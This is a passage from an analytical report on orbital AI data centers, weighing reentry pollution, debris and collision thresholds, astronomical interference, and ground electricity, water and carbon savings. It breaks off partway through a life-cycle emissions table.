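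Maloney's results can't simply be multiplied to cover such fleets. If the vortex slowed in proportion to the alumina, 220,000 tonnes a year would slow it by 220%, an absurd result. At much smaller amounts, changes in the winds would already alter where the particles go, and so change the pattern of heating.

The chemical effects wouldn't grow in proportion to the tonnage either. When there are more particles, they collide more often and form larger clumps, which fall sooner and have less surface per kilogram. The amount of chlorine they can free is also limited. Both of these would reduce the damage per ton. But if far more particles shared the same amount of sulfuric acid, each would have a thinner coat and more bare surface for reactions, which could increase the damage per ton. Ozone loss could therefore rise more slowly than the tonnage at some levels and faster at others.

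### Possible remedies

Engineers could build satellites with less aluminum. In the inventories that Schulz and colleagues compared, aluminum alloys made up 54% of a satellite with a metal structure, but 27% to 35% of designs with 25% carbon fiber. Carbon fiber is light, so it wouldn't require extra launches. But it may leave soot when it burns, and Barker and Marais have recently added soot to their inventory of reentry pollution.

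Burning steel would mostly add iron to the atmosphere, and meteors already supply iron in large amounts. In the one-gigawatt example, replacing the 1,200 tonnes of aluminum alloy that would burn up each year with the same weight of steel would add about half as much iron as meteors do, whereas the same weight of aluminum is more than eight times the natural supply of aluminum. Steel parts usually weigh more, though, and every 10% of added satellite mass would mean four more launches a year. More of the steel would also survive reentry and hit the ground. *Environmental Design-for-Demise* (Sypek, Chinnappan and Kim, 2026) describes a chain of simulations, now being built, that runs from the hot surface of a satellite to the global atmosphere and should let designers compare materials and reentry paths.

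Longer-lasting satellites would reduce both metal and nitrogen oxides. If satellites lasted ten years instead of five, the mass re-entering each year in the one-gigawatt example would halve to 2,000 tonnes, so a longer life would be worthwhile even if it made each satellite somewhat heavier. But newer chips do more work with the same power, so an operator who kept satellites for ten years might need a larger fleet to do the same amount of computing, which would cancel some of the reduction. Lighter satellites avoid this drawback. At 9 kg per kilowatt, 1,800 tonnes a year would re-enter in the same example, even with five-year lifetimes.

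Operators could also park old satellites in a higher orbit, as they do with geostationary satellites, which orbit almost 36,000 km up. *Space Sustainability* considers this unworkable in low Earth orbit, where many small satellites have no engines. Moving a satellite from 650 km to above 2,000 km would take a change in speed of about 630 meters per second, roughly five times what it takes to dip its orbit into denser air. Parking satellites would avoid the air pollution from burning them up, but the risk of collisions would grow as they accumulated. Everything now in orbit weighs about 15,100 tonnes, and one gigawatt of computing would add that much in less than four years.

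The last option is to build satellites that stay largely intact and steer them into a remote part of the ocean. Engineers have been working toward the opposite, called design for demise, where as much of the satellite as possible burns up so that falling pieces don't kill anyone. Schulz and colleagues point out that design for demise makes air pollution worse. A satellite meant to survive would need tougher, heavier parts, and enough fuel and working thrusters at the end of its life to aim for the ocean. If it failed in orbit, it would come down in a random place and leave more debris than today's designs do.

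It would still heat the air and make nitrogen oxides, though perhaps in smaller amounts. If Vliex and colleagues' lower rate for reusable parts applied, the example's 4,000 tonnes of satellites would produce 700 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year instead of 4,000, and most of the metal would end up on the seabed.

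## Tracking data and simulations of crowding in orbit

Operators can steer a satellite only while it responds to commands. A dead satellite stays in orbit until drag removes it, which can take less than a year in a low orbit and centuries in a high one. Until then, it can hit other objects. Larger fleets increase both the number of dead satellites and the number of objects they could hit.

### What is in orbit now

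ESA's annual space environment report (2026) lists 44,964 tracked objects around Earth at the end of 2025. Of these, 25,060 stay within low Earth orbit, including 14,906 satellites, both working and dead. Most smaller pieces are untracked, but ESA estimates that there are 1.2 million between 1 and 10 cm across and 130 million between 1 mm and 1 cm.

SpaceX's Starlink network makes up about two thirds of all working satellites and a third of everything tracked in low Earth orbit, according to SIDC's *What floats around comes around*.

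ESA counts the close approaches that hypothetical satellites of 6 square meters would have in a year, rather than giving a worldwide total. It includes only approaches with a collision risk above one in a million, and none of its sample orbits had more than about 40. In the lower orbits, more and more of these approaches involve other working satellites, while higher up most still involve debris.

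The best count of avoidance maneuvers comes from SpaceX's twice-yearly reports to the FCC (SpaceX, 2026). Its satellites made 207,152 maneuvers between December 2025 and May 2026, and 148,696 in the previous half-year. Space.com's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* reports the total for the year as over 355,000.

A maneuver does not necessarily mean a near miss, because SpaceX moves a satellite when the risk of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the industry standard is 1 in 10,000. If the risk had been only 3 in 10 million each time, skipping all the maneuvers would have caused about one collision every nine years. Collisions would have been more frequent than that, because some approaches are much riskier than the minimum.

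In 22 cases over the half-year, a Starlink satellite failed to reduce collision risk as planned. In 12 cases, radar had tracked the other object inconsistently. Five involved newly launched satellites that nobody had yet screened properly, and two involved satellites whose operators had shared poor position data or none. A data service outage caused the other three. That is about one failure per 9,400 maneuvers, but this low rate depends on good information about other operators' satellites.

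### How collisions multiply

If satellites drift at random through a shell of space, the expected number of collisions is

$$\text{collisions per year} = \frac{N^2 \sigma v}{2U}$$

Here $N$ is the number of satellites, $\sigma$ is the target area that two of them present to each other, $v$ is their relative speed over a year, and $U$ is the volume of the shell. $N$ is squared because each satellite can hit any of the others, so doubling $N$ roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs.

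In a shell 10 km thick at an altitude of 650 km, the height in Google's design, a thousand drifting satellites of 6 square meters each, meeting at 7.5 km a second, would have about one collision every two years. Two thousand would have about two a year.

Each collision produces fragments that can destroy other satellites. Atmospheric drag pulls the fragments down, but the air thins quickly with height, so fragments stay up much longer in higher orbits. If collisions create fragments faster than drag removes them, the amount of debris keeps growing. This is called the Kessler syndrome, after Donald Kessler, who described it in 1978.

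ESA simulated the next 200 years, running each scenario 100 times. Debris in low Earth orbit increased even without further launches. With launches and disposal continuing as they are, ESA's index of long-term risk reached four times the level it considers sustainable. That scenario includes planned constellations as well as those in orbit. However, the current results start from January 2025, a year before SpaceX applied for its million satellites, so they may well leave out the data center fleets.

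### How many satellites a height can hold

Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, calculated how large a fleet can grow before its own fragments become a lasting problem. The central condition is simple:

$$F \times T \times r = 1$$

$F$ is the number of fragments from one breakup that are heavy enough to destroy another satellite, and Lewis uses 112. $T$ is the number of years a fragment spends at that height, and $r$ is the number of satellites each fragment destroys per year. Their product is the number of new breakups each breakup causes. Because $r$ rises with the size of the fleet, Lewis can solve for the fleet size at which the product reaches one.

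Above that size, the fragments multiply without limit, which Lewis calls a runaway environment. Between that size and a lower threshold, the environment is "unstable", and the amount of debris grows but eventually levels off. Below the lower threshold, the amount of debris declines.

The thresholds fall steeply with altitude. For 490 kg satellites, like those in Amazon's internet network, the runaway threshold at 700 km is 40,272 satellites and the unstable threshold is 4,845. At 1,800 km, the runaway threshold is about seven satellites and the unstable threshold is less than one. Lewis gives the two figures for 1,800 km in reverse, which is probably a mistake, because the unstable threshold is always the lower one in the formula.

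The runaway threshold also depends on satellite size. At 700 km, it drops from 40,272 to 16,824 for satellites with the dimensions of a current Starlink satellite, which has 16 times the area.

Nine of the 16 constellations that Lewis examined exceed at least one threshold, and six exceed the runaway one. Four of those six are orbital data centers:

| Fleet | Satellites planned | Result |
|---|---|---|
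| SpaceX, Starmind | 1,000,000 | Runaway, whether the satellites are Starlink-sized or larger |
| Starcloud | 88,000 | Unstable with satellites like its 50-kg test craft; runaway if they are at least twice as heavy and large |
| Blue Origin, Project Sunrise | 51,600 | Runaway, judging by 300 satellites at 1,800 km |
| Cowboy Space, Stampede | 20,000 | Unstable with 490-kg satellites; runaway with Starlink-sized ones |

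Most of the assumptions favor the operators. Lewis treats each fleet as alone in an empty orbit, assumes that avoidance maneuvers prevent 99% of collisions, and spreads the satellites evenly around the globe, although data centers would crowd into a few sun-synchronous orbits. In an earlier study with Kessler, Lewis found that the objects already between 520 and 1,000 km exceeded the critical number, but that calculation left out avoidance maneuvers and was probably too pessimistic.

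The main weakness of the new results is that they give no timescale. "Runaway" describes what happens over unlimited time, so a fleet could exceed the threshold and still operate for decades without serious problems. For a regulator deciding on a license, the thresholds are therefore more useful as a warning than as a forecast.

### One failure in a hundred

Lewis assumes that 1% of satellites fail and drift. Above about 500 km, drag lowers an orbit far more slowly than an engine does, so this share largely determines how many uncontrolled satellites accumulate.

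For SpaceX's plan, 1% means 10,000 dead satellites for every million launched. Keeping a million working means launching 200,000 a year, of which about 2,000 would fail. The number adrift at any time then depends on how long they take to come down:

| Time to fall out of orbit | Dead satellites adrift |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 2,000 |
| 5 years | 10,000 |
| 25 years | 50,000 |

The last figure is more than everything tracked in orbit today.

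Working satellites can steer around dead ones, but two dead satellites can collide because neither can maneuver. According to Lewis, SpaceX has told the FCC that each satellite will weigh 3,000 kg and have an area of 800 square meters. A flat panel seen from random directions shows half its area on average, or 400 square meters here. If 10,000 such satellites drifted at random through a band 500 km thick, the collision formula gives about 60 collisions a year, compared with two or three if 2,000 were adrift. The real numbers could be lower because satellites that share an orbital plane travel in roughly the same direction. For comparison, ESA attributes only about six of the 661 known breakups in orbit to collisions between tracked objects.

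The assumed 1% failure rate may be too high for SpaceX. Lewis notes that about 1.3% of all Starlinks launched have failed, though relatively few of them lost the ability to maneuver or deorbit. SpaceX's latest filing lists four disposal failures over about seven months, and two more satellites that lost contact after starting their descent. At that pace, roughly 0.5% of the fleet would become uncontrollable over a five-year life. That would halve the numbers in the table and cut collisions among dead satellites to a quarter.

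Satellite failures are much less serious in low orbits. One of the four failed Starlinks was at about 462 km, and SpaceX expects drag to bring it down in ten months. A satellite that failed at 1,000 km or more would remain a hazard for generations.

### The dawn-dusk orbit and large panels

Data centers would compete for a small part of this space because they need steady sunlight, and the dawn-dusk orbit offers the most. Communications networks, by contrast, spread their satellites around the globe to reach customers. Companies can place their data center fleets at different altitudes, but in a dawn-dusk orbit they would all follow the same line between day and night.

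Sun-synchronous orbits also contain some of the worst debris. The Chinese weather satellite Fengyun-1C broke up in one at about 850 km in 2007, and a Long March rocket stage broke up in a similar orbit in 2022. ESA lists both among the breakups that left the most tracked fragments. Sun-synchronous orbits all pass close to the poles, so the paths of satellites and debris in different orbital planes repeatedly cross there.

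Computing satellites would also be much bigger targets. At Turyshev's 5.6 square meters of solar panel per kilowatt, the one-gigawatt example needs 5.6 square kilometers of panel. Half of that area, to allow for the panels' angle, is still about ten times the combined area of everything now in low Earth orbit. The example would add 20,000 tonnes to the roughly 8,700 tonnes already there.

Large panels have the advantage of increasing drag, which brings dead satellites down sooner. Debris hits a dead satellite with twice the area for the same weight twice as often, but the satellite falls in about half the time, so its total risk of a hit stays roughly the same. Working satellites don't get this benefit, because they have to use their engines to counter the drag and stay in orbit for their full lives.

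### Google's 81 satellites

Google's example cluster raises a separate problem because its satellites would fly less than 200 m from their neighbors. Blue Origin plans 300 to 1,000 satellites per orbital plane. If evenly spaced at an altitude of 650 km, they would be at least 44 km apart.

The space scientist Akhavan-Tafti (2025), in *Google's plan to put data centers in the sky*, warns that one impact could destroy a satellite and throw it into its neighbors, setting off a cascade through the whole cluster. Changes in solar activity also alter the density of the thin air in orbit with little warning, which pushes satellites with large panels off course. Akhavan-Tafti argues that the satellites would need to detect debris themselves and coordinate their movements, and writes that the current design lacks this ability.

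If each of the cluster's 81 satellites made avoidance maneuvers as often as SpaceX's newer satellites do, about 46 times a year, the cluster would make about ten a day. Google could reduce that number by setting a less cautious threshold for maneuvering. But a maneuver that is routine for a lone satellite could put one of these in a neighbor's path, so the cluster would often have to move as a whole.

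Fragments are more likely to cause the cascade than bumps between satellites, which drift past each other at only about a meter per second and would be unlikely to shatter at that speed. A neighbor 150 m away with 100 square meters of panels would be hit by about one in 2,800 fragments flying off in random directions. With Lewis's 112 large fragments and eight neighbors at that distance, the chance of hitting at least one neighbor is more than one in four.

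The impact would also produce many smaller fragments, and their orbits would keep crossing the point of impact. But fragments usually leave a breakup much more slowly than orbital debris hits a satellite, so they would be more likely to damage a neighboring satellite than to break it apart. It therefore seems plausible that several satellites would be lost to one impact, but less likely that a chain reaction would destroy all 81.

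Akhavan-Tafti also estimates that the cluster would encounter debris larger than a grain of sand every five seconds, but this is hard to check. If the 130 million pieces between 1 mm and 1 cm that ESA estimates are in orbit were spread evenly through low Earth orbit, one would pass through the cluster about every five minutes, and nearly all would miss the satellites. Pieces smaller than 1 mm are more numerous and might explain the difference.

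Google has not answered the warning in any detail. Despite its headline, SatNews' *Google Addresses Orbital Debris Risks for Project Suncatcher AI Constellation* (2026) quotes no Google statement about debris. It says that Google's research points to a need for advanced autonomous flight control. Its only quotation is from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about starting with "tiny, tiny racks of machines".

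In their design study, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculated that the satellites could hold their formation with little fuel. This addresses the risk of satellites drifting into each other, but not what happens after debris hits one. The two satellites planned for 2027 can test how well Google controls a pair, but not whether a cluster of 81 could survive an impact.

### Clearing orbits and burning metal

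International guidelines give operators up to 25 years to remove a satellite from low Earth orbit after its mission ends. In 2022, the FCC shortened this to five years for the satellites it licenses, and ESA adopted the same limit for its own projects in 2023. Compliance is worst for heavy satellites. Among those over 1,000 kg that have finished their missions since 2020, only 57% will leave orbit within 25 years.

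Even five years is too long for a very large fleet. An operator can meet the rule by lowering a satellite partway, shutting it down and letting drag bring it down from there. If SpaceX retired 200,000 satellites a year and each drifted for the full five years, a million uncontrolled satellites would be descending at any time, as many as were in operation.

SpaceX already steers its Starlinks until they reenter, or nearly so. At the rate of descent Lewis assumes, a satellite takes about four months to come down from 650 km. About 67,000 would then be descending at once, all still able to maneuver to avoid collisions. Lewis found that this method consistently raises the number of satellites an orbit can hold. In its *Orbital Debris Assessment Report (ODAR)*, filed with the FCC, Starcloud also promises satellites that operators can control throughout their lives and dispose of reliably.

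Burning up satellites to clear them from orbit releases metal into the upper atmosphere. SpaceX burned up 260 Starlinks between December 2025 and May 2026 and took another 349 out of service, according to the Tom's Hardware article *SpaceX vaporizes 260 Starlink satellites in six months using Earth's atmosphere*.

Keeping orbits clear adds to air pollution mainly when operators retire satellites early. A satellite of a given mass leaves about the same amount of alumina whether it takes four months or 25 years to come down, so once a fleet reaches a steady size, faster disposal doesn't change how much burns up each year. SpaceX removes satellites when it expects trouble, and acknowledges that this may include "a considerable number of satellites that would never experience a failure". If the operator of the one-gigawatt example retired satellites after four years instead of five to avoid failures,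 5,000 tonnes would come down each year instead of 4,000.

Longer-lasting satellites would put less metal into the air and could also make orbits safer, provided they stayed reliable. When satellites lasted eight years instead of five, two of the communications fleets that Lewis tested dropped below thresholds they had exceeded, because fewer satellites were traveling up and down.

### The night sky

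Satellites also leave bright streaks in astronomers' images. *Large or bright satellite constellations* (Hainaut, 2026) simulated SpaceX's million satellites as seen from the European Southern Observatory in Chile. More than an hour into full darkness, satellites still crossed more than half of the sky. A five-minute exposure pointed straight up had more than eight trails on average, and one pointed at the worst parts of the sky had more than 20.

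Hainaut treats a 5-arcsecond-wide strip along each trail as lost. The simulated camera's image is 360 arcseconds across, so eight trails would spoil about 11% of it and 20 would spoil up to 28%. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, also in Chile, would get a similar number of trails in just 15 seconds. Its images are 35 times wider, so the strips would cover only about 0.3% of each image, but a bright satellite can overload its detectors and create extra false trails.

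To prevent that, astronomers ask operators to keep satellites fainter than magnitude 7 at a height of 550 km. Higher magnitudes mean fainter objects, and magnitude 7 is about the faintest people can see without a telescope. Staying within this limit would protect Rubin's detectors but wouldn't remove the trails. A satellite at the limit would appear over 400 times brighter than the faintest object Rubin can detect, even with its light smeared across the image.

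Nobody knows how bright the data center satellites will be. The largest communications satellites now in orbit, built by AST SpaceMobile, have 223-square-meter antennas and are about 36 times brighter than the limit. SpaceX's data center satellites would have more than three times that area. In a dawn-dusk orbit, their Sun-facing panels would be nearly edge-on to people directly below, so the satellites might look fainter than their size suggests. Observers farther to the side would see more of the panels.

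The satellites would also scatter a little light across the whole sky. Hainaut estimates that 60,000 satellites at the recommended brightness would add 0.01% to the natural glow of a dark sky. A million would add about 0.2%, still less than the light pollution at the best observatories. Debris could brighten the sky more. An earlier study that Hainaut cites estimated that fragments from large constellations might add about 10%, though Hainaut thinks that estimate needs refinement.

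Hainaut recommends keeping the total below about 100,000 satellites, even if all of them meet the brightness limit, so that astronomers lose no more observations to trails than they already lose to technical faults. Starcloud's 88,000 satellites, the subject of American Astronomical Society (2026) comments to the FCC, would nearly reach that total alone and would slightly exceed it when added to the more than 14,000 satellites already working.

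## Records of the electricity and water that data centers use on the ground

If orbital data centers would save electricity, water and land on the ground, regulators can weigh those savings against the soot, the metal and the crowded orbits. The companies behind these projects rarely quantify the savings, but records from existing data centers give a fair idea of how large the savings could be.

### What the companies expect to save

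Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that computing in space has the benefit of "minimizing the impact on terrestrial resources such as land and water". They don't estimate how much of these resources it would save. Google's public announcement, *Meet Project Suncatcher* (2025), mentions solar power but not water or land.

In *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), its reply to objections at the FCC, SpaceX makes the stronger claim that its fleet is the most sustainable way to meet demand for AI. It says the fleet would relieve power grids, conserve cooling water and remove the need for "vast land-based facilities", but gives no amounts for any of these. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX's original application also contrasted radiators in space with cooling systems on land that need large volumes of water.

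Starcloud (2026) told the FCC that expanding on the ground would require expensive, disruptive grid upgrades and that building data centers and power stations harms communities and the environment. It also expects their waste heat to become a problem eventually.

Starcloud is the only one of the three to give a figure for water. In the company's white paper, *Why we should train AI in space*, Feilden, Oltean and Johnston (2024) calculate that a 40-megawatt data center on the ground would use 1.7 million tonnes of water in ten years. The figure follows from their assumption of half a liter per kilowatt-hour. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation* (2026), the startup Orbital has since applied to launch up to 100,000 satellites with about 10 gigawatts of computing, which would use no electricity, land or water from the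 ground.

### How much electricity data centers use

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 (one TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours). World electricity consumption that year was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centers accounted for about 1.7%. The agency expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world total. Data centers built for AI are growing fastest, and their consumption rose by 50% in 2025.

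Data centers use a much larger share of electricity in the United States. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate the share at 4.7% in 2024, or 192 TWh, based on shipments of servers and AI chips and estimates of how much power each one draws. They expect it to reach 11.8% in 2030, or 649 TWh, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

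The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. An increase from 192 to 649 TWh in the United States would be about 85% of the growth that the IEA expects worldwide between 2024 and 2030. The IEA thinks that shortages of grid connections, equipment and chips make faster growth unlikely in the near term. Smith and colleagues don't model changes in the availability of grid power, so their forecast may be too high. Companies give limited grid power as their reason for moving data centers to orbit.

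Google's data centers used over 42 TWh in 2025, 11.8 TWh more than in 2024, according to New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*. One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 TWh, so putting the one-gigawatt example in orbit would have offset about nine months of Google's growth. The prototype now in orbit could save only 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year even if its chips ran nonstop, and Google's data centers use nearly 5 million times that.

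The 485 TWh of electricity that data centers use each year averages 55 gigawatts, or about 0.11 milliwatts of waste heat per square meter of the Earth's surface. That is a small fraction of the 4.1 milliwatts per square meter that Vliex and colleagues found for rockets in 2022, excluding carbon dioxide. The waste heat that concerns Starcloud may matter near a large data center, but it is a poor reason to launch more rockets to protect the climate.

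### Water at the data center and at the power plant

"Water use" can mean withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a data center takes from a river, aquifer or city supply. Consumption is the part it doesn't return, mostly because the water evaporates.

*How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) compiles figures from Google, Microsoft and a journal article for 65 sites. The median site withdrew about 168 million liters a year, nearly seven times as much as a large office building. Annual withdrawals ranged from under 400,000 liters to 5.3 billion liters. At the 36 sites with data on both withdrawal and consumption, the median share of withdrawn water consumed was 74%, compared with about 12% for American public water supplies as a whole. About three-quarters of the water withdrawn was of drinking quality.

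Yearly totals understate the strain on a town's water supply. Data centers need the most water on the hottest days, when their demand can be 3 to 30 times the average, and the town has to build pipes and treatment plants for that peak. Cooley and Shimabuku also cite an analysis in which two-thirds of the data centers built or in development since 2022 were in areas of high water stress. Moving one of those to orbit would help local water supplies far more than moving one from a wet region, even if both used the same amount of water.

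The industry compares sites of different sizes by dividing the water consumed on site by the electricity the computers use. Cooley and Shimabuku give a modeled average of 0.36 liters per kilowatt-hour for American data centers in 2023 and about 1.8 for those built for AI. They attribute the difference to the denser heat of AI servers. Density probably matters because it pushes operators toward cooling with water, since a kilowatt-hour produces the same amount of heat in any server.

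The higher figure is close to the physical limit. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing one kilowatt-hour takes about 1.5 liters. A data center must also remove heat from its pumps, fans and power equipment, which could bring the total to about 1.8 liters. A site would have to rely on evaporation almost all year to consume that much.

Google falls in between. It consumed 10.9 billion gallons (41 billion liters) of water in 2025, 34% more than in 2024, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). That is about 0.95 liters per kilowatt-hour of its total electricity use. Google (2026) also reports replenishing 78% of the fresh water it consumed, through 165 projects in 97 watersheds. This doesn't necessarily help a town with a data center, because the replenished water may be in a different watershed.

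Most of the water is consumed off site. Coal, gas and nuclear plants evaporate water to cool their steam, while wind turbines and solar panels need very little. Chip factories also need water. In the studies that Cooley and Shimabuku cite, off-site consumption is 2.4 to 12 times on-site consumption. The range may be so wide because on-site cooling varies so much. Multiplying 0.36 liters on site by 12, or 1.8 liters by 2.4, gives about 4.3 liters off site per kilowatt-hour. This is only a rough estimate, because Cooley and Shimabuku don't match the ratios to the on-site figures. It is plausible, though, because a power plant needs the same amount of water per kilowatt-hour however its customer cools the chips.

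### Cooling with less water

In evaporative cooling, warm water from the data center runs through a tower, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away. A closed loop recirculates the same liquid past the chips, but the heat still has to leave the building. If the loop passes its heat to an evaporative tower, the site can consume as much water as it would without the loop.

The loop can also end in a dry cooler, where fans blow outside air over pipes or fins. This consumes almost no water, but it can't cool the liquid below the temperature of the air. On hot days, the operator may have to run chillers, large refrigeration machines that need electricity. Some data centers avoid part of this electricity use by using dry cooling in cool weather and evaporation in summer. That saves water over the year but does little to reduce demand on the town's water supply on the hottest days.

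Google executive Koley says water cooling uses about 10% less energy than air cooling, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Plans To Return More Water Than It Uses In Data Centres*. By that figure, switching from water to air would raise energy use by about 11%. Feilden and colleagues assume less energy goes to cooling, with chillers taking 5% of a ground data center's power.

Generating that extra 11% at 4.3 liters per kilowatt-hour would consume about 0.48 liters off site for every kilowatt-hour the data center used before. An AI data center that stopped evaporating 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour would still save about 1.3 liters overall. A site that had evaporated only 0.36 liters would slightly increase total consumption, although it would leave more water for the people living nearby. With wind or solar power, nearly all the on-site saving would remain.

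A cold climate makes dry cooling easier. In June 2026, Google began building an air-cooled data center in Horndal, Sweden, where residents had worried years earlier that it would take water from a nearby lake, according to PPC Land.

### What one gigawatt in orbit would save

At full power, the example would use 8.76 TWh of electricity a year, about 1.8% of what all data centers used in 2025. The table shows the water use for that much electricity at each published or estimated rate.

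| Basis | Liters per kWh | Billion liters a year for one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| On site, US average for 2023 | 0.36 | 3.2 |
| On site, Starcloud's assumption | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| On site, Google's average for 2025 | 0.95 | 8.3 |
| On site, AI data centers | 1.8 | 15.8 |
| Off site, rough estimate | 4.3 | 38 |

Adding the off-site water to the lowest and highest on-site figures gives 41 to 54 billion liters a year. Starcloud's white paper counts only on-site water, so it leaves out what could be the largest saving from moving a data center off a grid that runs on coal, gas or nuclear power.

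The 8.76 TWh is probably too high for many uses. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers draw 20% of their rated power when idle. They expect servers in 2030 to run at 80% of capacity when training models and 20% when answering users' requests. If power rises steadily from idle to full load, a training server would draw 84% of its rated power on average and one answering requests only 36%. A gigawatt of satellites that took over answering requests would then replace about 3.2 TWh of computing electricity on the ground, plus whatever the buildings needed for cooling. An operator could fill the idle hours with other work, but this would save more electricity on the ground only if that work would otherwise have run there.

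Feilden and colleagues expect satellites to be about as efficient as the best large data centers on the ground, with similar overhead (the power used for anything besides computing). Google's data centers already use 83% less overhead energy than the industry average, according to Trellis. Satellites would still save grid power because they generate their own.

Companies would still have to make chips for data centers in orbit. Smith and colleagues assume that AI chips on the ground last five years, the same life that most satellite designers assume, so moving to orbit wouldn't reduce the number of replacements. It could require more of them, since nobody can repair a satellite's computers. Moving to orbit therefore wouldn't save any water that the off-site estimate includes for chip making.

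Launches also use fuel and water. A little over a fifth of Starship's 5,000 tonnes of propellant is methane, which contains about 15 million kilowatt-hours of energy. The example's 40 launches a year would burn about 0.6 TWh of methane, equivalent to 7% of the electricity the computers use. With Turyshev's heaviest satellites, the share would be 20%. Water at the launch pad matters less. Even if each launch used a million gallons, a deliberately high estimate, 40 launches would use about 150 million liters a year, or 5% of the lowest on-site figure in the table.

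One gigawatt in orbit could save a meaningful amount of electricity and water, but data centers are growing so fast that consumption on the ground would keep rising. To keep ground electricity use at its 2025 level through 2030, companies would need about 53 gigawatts in orbit to absorb all the growth the IEA expects. At the example's 20 kg per kilowatt, that would take about 10,600 Starship launches, then about 2,100 a year for replacements.

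### The best new ground site

The savings also depend on what a company would build instead. A one-gigawatt orbital data center might save 50 billion liters of water a year compared with an evaporatively cooled data center on a coal-heavy grid. An air-cooled data center with its own solar panels, wind turbines and batteries would use very little water and no grid power, so an orbital one would save almost none of either. Starcloud's claim of ten times lower carbon emissions also depends on the baseline, which is a ground data center that runs on natural gas generators, according to Scientific American's *Data Centers in Space Aren’t as Wild as They Sound*.

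An orbital data center would still use less land than the solar-powered site. Feilden and colleagues calculate that 5 gigawatts in orbit would need a solar array 4 km by 4 km, or 3.2 square kilometers per gigawatt. They estimate that a panel in space produces over five times as much energy as the same panel on the ground. A solar-powered data center on the ground would therefore need more than 16 square kilometers of panels per gigawatt, plus space between the rows. A company that bought grid power would need much less land of its own, but the power plants supplying it might consume more water. An advocate can't fairly claim both the largest land saving and the largest water saving, because they come from comparisons with different kinds of ground site.

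### Grid connections and local opposition

Advocates reply that the best ground site may be impossible to build in time. New large data centers in the United States and Europe wait five to eight years for a grid connection, according to Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*. Cooley and Shimabuku write that local opposition has stopped some projects, temporarily or permanently. They cite a report that found more construction setbacks in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

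Some developers avoid the wait by generating power on site. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas-fired generation at data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. To provide reliable power, developers have to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center needs. Gas turbines are also scarce, so the IEA isn't sure that generating power on site is faster. About a fifth of the American projects have started land clearing or construction.

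Feilden and colleagues mention that in 2024, the AI company xAI brought mobile gas generators to its data center in Memphis because the grid couldn't yet supply enough power. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for investors, describes the company's data centers in and around Memphis as part of a gigawatt-scale cluster. Delays in getting grid power are real, but SpaceX's own data centers show that a determined company can work around them. The IEA also finds that the capacity of the largest AI sites more than tripled in 18 months.

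This reply weakens the claim about savings. If local opposition or a lack of grid power would have prevented a ground data center anyway, putting its computers in orbit doesn't save any electricity or water. It adds computing that wouldn't otherwise exist, along with the launches. Orbit saves electricity and water on the ground only if the company would eventually have found a site there. An orbital fleet could do the most good by replacing a gas-powered data center already approved for a dry region.

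Orbit is not a quick way to avoid the delays either. SpaceX expects to begin deploying its computing satellites in 2028 at the earliest, and a developer who joined a five-year grid queue today would have power by the end of 2031. For now, off-grid power is also cheaper on the ground than in orbit. Forethought estimates that solar power in orbit would match the cost of round-the-clock off-grid power on the ground only when launches cost about $250 per kilogram, a sixth of the present cost.

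## Carbon accounts that compare orbit with the ground

Saving electricity on the ground helps the climate a lot if it would have come from a gas plant, but hardly at all if it would have come from a hydroelectric dam. Building and launching satellites causes emissions before an orbital data center can save any, and burning them up at the end of their lives causes more. Researchers and companies have estimated whether the savings outweigh these emissions. Their results for orbit range from a tenth of the emissions on the ground to ten times as much.

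These accounts use CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, which converts each pollutant into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, usually over 100 years. A kilogram of methane counts as about 30 kg of CO2e. Carbon intensity is the CO2e emitted per unit of something useful, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity or a second of computing.

The usual method is life-cycle assessment, which covers everything from mining the raw materials to disposal. *Space Sustainability* describes four stages. Analysts first decide what to compare and which processes to include, then list what those processes use and emit. Next they convert the emissions into effects such as warming, and finally interpret the result, often going back to revise an earlier stage. ESA maintains a database of space-industry processes for the second stage. Most of the disagreement about orbital data centers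 comes from what analysts include in the first stage and how much warming they assign to each pollutant in the third.

### From a rocket to a kilowatt-hour

Ohs, Stock and colleagues (2025), in *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit*, made the most widely quoted estimate. The team, at Saarland University in Germany, wrote a program called ESpaS that calculates the carbon intensity of the same computer on the ground and in orbit:

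$$\text{carbon intensity} = \frac{\text{operational emissions} + \text{embodied emissions}}{\text{work done}}$$

Operational emissions come from the electricity the computer uses. Embodied emissions come from making the computer and, if it is on a satellite, from launching the satellite and burning it up in the atmosphere.

For the launch, the program divides the emissions from building each rocket stage by the number of times it flies, adds the emissions from fuel, and divides the total by the payload mass. For a Falcon 9 flight, it counts 21 tonnes of CO2e for a first stage that flies 20 times, 109 tonnes for a second stage that flies once, and 234 tonnes for fuel. With a payload of 17.5 tonnes, this is 20.8 kg of CO2e per kilogram. Reentry adds more because it creates nitrogen oxides. The paper's results correspond to totals of 51.7 kg per kilogram launched on Falcon 9 and 34.4 kg on Starship.

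The ground and orbital computers each run on their own solar panels and battery, and Ohs and colleagues assume five years of operation. The table gives the power supply's emissions in grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, with the battery's share found by subtraction.

| Part of the power supply | Ground | Orbit, Falcon 9 | Orbit, Starship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 14.0 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
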